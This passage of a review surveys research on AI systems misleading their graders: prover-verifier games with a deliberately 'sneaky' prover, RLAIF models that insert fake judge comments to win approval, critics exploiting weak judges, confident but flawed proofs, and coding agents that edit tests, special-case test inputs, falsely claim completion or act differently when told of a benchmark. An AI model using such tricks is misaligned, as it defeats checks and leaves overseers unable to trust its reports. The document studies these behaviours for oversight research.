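Evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. According to the abstract, people became less accurate at checking its solutions as training went on, but this finding comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have had the opposite effect. Accuracy remained fairly high throughout, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. They also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average portion became sounder over the rounds, while the worst one stayed very poor, which suggests that later solutions were mostly sound apart from a single flaw. This is consistent with the pilot but does not establish that people missed the flaws more often.

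### The cost in accuracy

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training only for correctness, which would put the starting model's accuracy at around 40%.

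Part of the loss probably arises because the model uses the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so a habit that makes the text easier to read may get in the way of solving the problem. Using one model for both roles may also have added to the loss. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to give wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think they may have overestimated the loss. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to explain the answer.

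Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver only to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A translator model rewrites each of its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator argues for a wrong answer instead. It receives the right answer in advance, so it does not need to solve the problem in order to avoid it. Their solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On 1,024 test problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, they measured these accuracies:

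| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system was necessarily about as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people can check them, which is the more important question. They also warn that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. Letting it do so might remove much of the loss without a separate translator.

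Separating the two jobs creates a new difficulty, because the translator has to explain a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the translator from making such explanations too convincing, but after training it has no answer key to identify the wrong answers. It also writes each explanation to support an answer that is already fixed, and explanations of this kind made Palod and colleagues' participants slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. A verifier trained against sneaky translations might prevent this, but only a study with human raters could show that it does.

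### From deliberate to unintended deception

The sneaky prover is a clear case of what Wen and colleagues call intended sophistry. It is prompted to include a subtle flaw in its solution without revealing it, and its reward depends on the answer being wrong. This makes it a useful stress test, because a verifier that withstands a prover trained to fool it should more easily catch accidental errors of the same kind. But the sneaky prover doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce misleading solutions, because ordinary training does not reward answers for being wrong.

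A sneaky prover's errors may also differ from those of a model that misleads people unintentionally. The sneaky prover can change one step in the solution to a problem it can solve, while the other model is more likely to mislead people on problems it can't solve, where its whole approach may be wrong. A verifier that has learned to look for one altered step in an otherwise sound solution could miss a mistaken approach.

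Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the game that is closer to RLHF. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. With enough training against a weak verifier, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% while it still received high scores. This is good evidence that a model can learn to fool an automatic checker without being instructed to deceive, even on easy problems.

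There is much less evidence about people. In the same ten-person pilot, raters were about equally accurate on solutions from the end of each of three successive rounds, so retraining the verifier apparently did not help people. To find out whether the training had made solutions more misleading, the researchers would have needed to compare them with solutions from before training, as Wen and colleagues did.

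The problems were also easy enough that the contractors knew all the mathematics, and most of them could have solved the problems with a pencil and a few more minutes. The small verifier was less capable than the prover, but the people were mainly short of time, as in the reading and programming experiments. Training against a weak model also helped people, which is encouraging, but this may not hold for problems that they could not solve themselves.

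### A key inside the training

Wen and colleagues used the answer key to measure what their models had learned from fallible rewards. The prover-verifier game uses the key in training, to determine which solutions the verifier learns to accept and which earn the prover a reward. The game therefore can't show what happens when a verifier learns from raters who have been misled.

Because the answer key covers only final answers, the verifier may also learn to accept flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number. This is probably a minor problem for grade-school mathematics, where flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

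Anyone with an answer key can check a solution against it, so the method is useful only if its benefits extend to problems without a key. The benefits did extend to GSM8K problems that the models had not seen in training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on a varied set of subjects with known answers would also make solutions easier to check in subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. They expect the method to be less relevant where correct answers are too difficult or expensive to collect. The method also requires a fixed set of possible final answers, which a research plan does not have.

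## Harder mathematics: answers withheld from training, and proofs

Some experimenters, unlike Kirchner and colleagues, keep the answer key out of training. They train a model on a judge's verdicts and use the key only to measure how often the model is right. The judges in these experiments are language models, not people, and the model in training often learns to win their approval with wrong answers. Harder problems often ask for a proof instead of a number, and somebody has to decide whether the proof is valid.

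### Training on a judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on problems like those of the AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number. (RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback.) The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model better at the task than itself.

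For each problem, the model reasons in private and then writes a solution for the judge to read. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right, and the reward is the share of verdicts that are favourable. Six favourable verdicts give a reward of 0.75.

In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. The critic receives the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. The same model writes both the solution and the critique, under different prompts, and learns from both. Developers would use only the solutions after training, so the critic serves only to make the reward more accurate. A third version rewards the model by checking its answers against the answer key, to estimate how well it could do with reliable feedback.

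### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

A rising reward has the same ambiguity as a rising approval rate. To resolve it, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the key. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

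MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. A judge that accepts almost everything scores close to 0, even if most answers are right. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking, because it means the reward is becoming less correlated with correctness.

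With c again the share of answers that are right, t and f the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and a the approval rate, this becomes

MCC = (t − f) × √(c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a))).

In the earlier worked example, MCC is 0.41 before training, 0.21 for the model that became more persuasive, and 0.34 for the model that became more accurate. Raters accepted the same share of the more accurate model's wrong answers as before and a slightly larger share of its right ones, so MCC can drop somewhat just because a model is right more often. A drop is much stronger evidence of hacking when accuracy also falls. If accuracy falls towards 50% while approval climbs, the square root grows, so MCC can fall only if the gap between t and f shrinks.

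### What the model learned without a critic

When Kenton and colleagues trained the model without a critic, reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems rose briefly and then declined. MCC fell steadily.

The model had found tricks that had little to do with mathematics, such as inserting comments into its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

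These tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. This is probably because impersonating the judge works on any problem, while a method for counting triangles helps with only a few.

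The team also tried having the judge pick the better of two solutions, which is how RLHF usually collects ratings. The hacking came sooner than with separate verdicts, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. The team had expected a correct solution to expose the faults of a wrong one beside it. The test was preliminary, but it doesn't support the hope that comparisons are safer than separate verdicts.

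### What the critic added

With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the peaks with the judge alone and with the answer key. That percentage is uncertain because the peak with the answer key comes from a single run. If it had been one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics, which treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, overstate the certainty of the 2.1-point gain.

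Stability after the peak matters more in practice. The researchers could find the peaks only because they had the answer key. A developer without one would see the reward climbing and have no reason to stop training, so a method that holds its accuracy is safer than one whose accuracy peaks and then collapses.

In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by overwhelming the judge with text. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised any excess. The critiques still used bold type, capital letters and emphatic claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Even 150 words may also be too few to explain a subtle error.

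Further tests suggest that the judge was a large part of the problem, and that the critic could learn where a solution goes wrong more easily than it could learn to convince the judge. When the researchers trained a critic directly on the answer key, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

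### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, and got a less reassuring result. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It harshly criticized solutions whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

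Accuracy can rise even with such a poor judge because training favours attempts that get more reward than others. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. The danger is that nothing maintains that difference as the critic improves.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an easier collection that their model could largely solve before training, and made room for improvement by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, so their model had more mathematics to learn and their critic had more real errors to find.

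This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated when they let it write at length. The short word limits may explain as much of the difference as the harder problems do, but no experiment has varied length and difficulty separately. Both teams found that a critic rewarded for winning will exploit a weak judge unless something restrains it.

### How much depends on the judge

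A better judge should be harder to fool, but it is less obvious whether this depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the model it grades. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training two small models on GSM8K against various judges, in 12 pairings. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model.

Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When the answer key determined the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had held it back. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the key.

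Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. The size of the judge's lead mattered less than expected. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to rule out either explanation. Even the most resistant judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end, up from around a fifth at the start.

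One wrong answer that this judge accepted contains a simple addition error rather than a trick, and a hurried person could easily miss it too. In the problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly finds 5, 8 and 28, then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurately weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The study did no training, but a developer would use such verdicts as rewards. A critic made the verdicts more accurate in three of five pairings, mainly because the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

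In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. These results can suggest a rule, but five pairings are too few to establish one. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument made no difference. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal helped only after they had weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

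No people rated the solutions in any of these experiments, so the results are good evidence about training on the verdicts of a fixed model judge but much weaker evidence about misleading people. They still matter because developers use such judges too. A human rater would notice at once if a solution pretended to be the judge, so the most common trick Kenton and colleagues found probably wouldn't work on people, though Wang's faulty sum might.

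### What a matching final answer leaves open

As with GSM8K, the answer keys in these experiments cover only final answers, so a solution with invalid reasoning can count as correct. Kenton and colleagues also told the judge to decide on the final answer alone. This makes judging harder, because a judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning can't reject the solution on that basis. It has to work out the answer itself, since flawed reasoning can still lead to the correct answer.

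How often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof varies greatly between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 expert graders judged over 5,000 proofs written by models. All the graders were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in national selection for it. For one set of contest problems, they examined the proofs behind correct final answers. Three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had similar accuracy on final answers. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%.

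Models give the right answer more often than they give correct reasoning, but the gap may be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 study, cites earlier work in which the gap was about 16 percentage points. In its own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models.

Rewarding only final answers may also teach habits that are harmful elsewhere. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs. One problem asked which whole numbers satisfy a condition. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but then gave the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for putting one answer in a box.

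### Proofs that look finished

The models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The best model earned only about 30% of the marks, and most earned under 5%. In a larger study, Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those.

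Confident presentation also misled model graders. Expert graders gave OpenAI's o3-mini an average of 0.9 marks out of 42 on the olympiad. When o3-mini graded the same proofs with a marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded 19.5.

Later models write much better proofs, but their mistakes can be harder to find. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple, unpublished conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. It nearly solved three, and disproved the researchers' conjecture in one of those. Its proofs for the other two seemed convincing, but Feldman and Karbasi found deep flaws when they checked the details. A less expert reader would have had little chance of noticing these flaws.

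*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof, and one proof took a new approach that impressed the referees.

The referees also found that some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, which is a problem for anyone who checks only a sample of a proof. If one step of a 40-step proof is false, a referee who checks ten steps at random has a one in four chance of finding it, and will otherwise have seen ten careful, correct steps.

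These studies do not show that training taught the models to mislead their graders. A model could write a proof with a gap because training rewarded convincing arguments, or because it failed to detect the gap.

### Experts in place of a key

Researchers can look up the answer to a contest problem, but they have to read a proof to check it. A reference proof is of limited help because a valid proof may take a different route. For most proofs, the answer key is therefore an expert's judgment, and experts can also be misled.

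Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10% of their proofs independently. The graders agreed 90.4% of the time. If each is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This gives an error rate of about 5% per grader. The true rate could be higher, because the graders' mistakes are probably not independent, since most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error. If an error is easy for one expert to overlook, a second will probably miss it too, and both will then accept a false proof. Double grading is therefore least likely to catch the most persuasive errors.

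Graders agree less when the scale is finer. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a set amount. On a scale from 0 to 7, two experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the 48 solutions and came within one mark on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Planting errors lets researchers control what a grader has to find, but the planted errors may differ from those a model makes when it doesn't know how to proceed.

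### Machine-checked proof

For some mathematics, a computer can replace the expert reader. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The proof's tone, length and confidence don't affect the check, and calling a hard step standard doesn't exempt it. A Lean proof covers every case the theorem describes, whereas hidden tests check a program on a limited number of inputs.

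If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written is true, but the idea behind a rejected proof may still be sound, because a small slip is enough for rejection. This made formal proof much harder for models than ordinary proof in 2025. On problems from the Putnam, a North American university contest, Dekoninck and colleagues' graders accepted nearly 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs in ordinary language. The best formal-proof model the researchers considered solved under 19% of the problems.

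By August 2026, models were proving new results this way. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that AI agents settled 147 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers with a budget of $50 per conjecture, and predicts about 216 with a budget of $200. Nobody had to judge whether the proofs were convincing, so making a false proof more persuasive would not have helped a model.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. An earlier project had automatically translated the conjectures in *OEIS Open* into formal statements, and such translations can contain errors that are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The identity (n − 5) + 5 = n, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, is therefore false if someone carelessly states it for natural numbers, because n = 3 gives 5. A model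 could disprove that statement, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but nobody would have learned anything about the original claim.

Rewarding a model for every accepted proof could teach it to exploit such slips, much as rewarding it for passing weak tests could teach it to exploit gaps in the tests. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem of a few lines may need a proof of many pages. But the checker must still understand both the mathematics and the formal language.

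Lean also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. The figure of 147 gives equal weight to a conjecture that would interest many mathematicians and one that would interest almost nobody. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems do it.

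## Real software changes: passing tests against maintainers' judgment

A contest program only has to give the right output, but a change to a working software project also has to fit the code around it. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they may refuse one that works. Many projects also have tests, so researchers can compare the test results with the maintainers' judgment of the same change and see what a test-based answer key misses. In one such study, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

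### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, collects problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or request) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and later resolved by a contributor. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. That change must pass every test in two sets, neither of which the model sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches changes that break something else.

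Contributors wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions, and many of the original problems turned out to be unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to report progress.

These tasks are closer to open-ended work than contest problems are. An issue describes what is wrong, but the programmer usually decides where and how to fix it, and several quite different changes may be acceptable.

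### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how such changes would fare in a real review. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written for 95 issues by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged (accepted into their code) years earlier. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people and some from AI, but not which were which.

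The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. METR treated this as the highest rate any model could be expected to reach, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers, compared with 34.9 points without it.

Those two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If A is the share of attempts that passed the tests and M the share that maintainers would merge, then

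A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives A ≈ 58 and M ≈ 23. Maintainers therefore refused about 61% of the changes that passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes did not fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of error, but a change refused for code quality may do everything the issue asked for. The mix of reasons varied by model. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests were now refused only for poor code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

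The gap remained under a more lenient standard, so fussiness over small details does not explain it. METR also asked how close each change was to being acceptable, and counted anything above 80% of the way as a success. About 85% of the human fixes reached that level, but the models' adjusted scores were about half their test scores. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

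METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one set of tasks and one way of running the models, and its newest model dates from September 2025. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

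### Maintainers as raters

Maintainers make mistakes too, and those in METR's study rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect changed standards, and others differences in taste. METR apparently had only one maintainer review each change, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would have agreed.

Dividing by 68% corrects for good changes that maintainers reject, but it assumes they never accept bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, their 39% acceptance rate for changes that passed the tests would mean that only about half of those changes were good, compared with 58% if they never accepted a bad one. If maintainers do accept some bad changes, the correction makes the tests look more reliable than they are.

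The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews. With ordinary sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so there is a gap even at the low end.

Other features of the study could have biased the maintainers in either direction. METR told them that the changes had passed automatic tests, which may have made them less watchful for bugs, and asked them to waive their usual requirement that contributors add new tests. Both probably helped the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which had already been reviewed and had been in their projects for years. They also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change.

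### An earlier study of longer tasks

METR had made a similar comparison in August 2025. In its *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

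| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the code worked, but of very little else. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took.

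Only four changes in this study passed the tests, which is too few to estimate how often passing work is unacceptable. If maintainers accepted 39% of such changes, as in the later study, they would still reject all four about 14% of the time. METR's staff were also stricter, since they counted missing tests as a fault, and they knew they were reading a model's work. The later study is better evidence on all these points, though its tasks were much smaller. Its human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

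### Tests that reject correct work

Both METR studies are mainly about changes that passed the tests but should have failed. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI instead looked for tests that fail correct changes. It took the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

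In 49 of these, the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name will fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one problem from a mathematics library, the original contributor had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

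OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole collection. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement was in problems that no model could fairly be expected to solve.

METR's results seem to conflict with this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. But METR did not choose these changes at random, and none of the faulty problems that OpenAI describes in detail comes from METR's three projects. The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would have merged the particular change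 that failed, which could be too poor to merge even if the test was unfair.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder successor from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of the collection), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249 (34.1%). Nobody describes a similar check of the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

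Many of the faults were again tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out something the tests required. Some descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher put the figure at 4.1%. People and models evidently disagree most about what the tests fail to check. This is also the hardest fault to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad change passes.

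### Answers that the models had already seen

Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top-scoring model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, but at least 27% were faulty, so it must have passed some of the faulty ones. Weak tests could explain part of this, and lucky guesses at unstated requirements could explain a little more. The model may also have already known some of the answers.

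The fixes in these collections and the discussions around them are public, so they easily end up in models' training data. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One task required an edit_only option that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

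OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the collection, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short piece of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled another fix, including a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, supplied details of both the description and the fix. These are the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff checked them by hand. They show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

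A model can also look up an answer while it works. In METR's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times found the human solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

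### Tests that a model can see or change

SWE-bench hides its tests, but programmers at work can normally read and edit theirs, and so can the models that help them. With this access, a model that can't make a program work may make the tests pass in some other way. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the resulting program looks much like one that works.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by making honest success impossible. It took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and altered the tests to contradict the problem descriptions. If a function should turn 2 into 4, an altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests required both 4 and 5. The instructions told the models to follow the description, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to edit the tests. Any model that passed must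 have ignored at least one of these instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered result. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the required answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second. One trick replaced an ordinary number with an object that compares as equal to anything.

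Hiding the tests reduced such passes to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible problems. Making the tests read-only restored that performance, but it only stopped models from editing the tests, not from passing them in other ways. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate of such passes on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

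The researchers also had other language models read the attempts and look for cheating. These judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the contest problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench problems, where the code is longer and spread over several files. So a trick that defeats the tests will often get past a model judge too.

Companies now report similar tests of their own models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two from system cards, the reports companies publish about a new model's behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. *Section 4a*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gives a cheating rate of 37.5%, or 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating.

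Later figures are much lower for some companies' models. By December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan had run an independent test in which agents could exploit flaws in their scoring or take other improper shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This test covers more than coding, so its results can't be read as a continuation of the earlier figures.

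Low rates may also be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in a task 34% of the time. When a line at the start described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1.

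The experimenter was also nearly misled. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions to other tasks as cheating, and at first the grader seemed to be wrong because the model's account of its work was so reasonable. But the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered. Someone who read only the account would have missed this and overruled a correct verdict.

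### What each fault does to a count of misled raters

A test-based answer key can thus be incomplete, wrong, leaked or gamed. Each of these flaws would distort an experiment on misled raters, but not all in the same direction.

Suppose that 50 of 100 changes are good and 50 are bad, as in the example at the start. Raters accept 40 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. The table shows what an experimenter would calculate from a sound answer key and from keys with each fault.

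| Key | False positive rate | False trust | Rater error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| Incomplete: passes 10 bad changes, of which raters accept 8 | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong: fails 10 good changes, of which raters accept 8 | 47% | 47% | 36% |
| Leaked: the model recalls fixes for 30 issues it would have got wrong | 40% | 11% | 24% |
| Gamed: 10 bad changes pass by a trick, and raters accept 8 | 30% | 20% | 24% |
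| Gamed: 10 bad changes pass by a trick, but raters accept only 2 | 45% | 30% | 36% |

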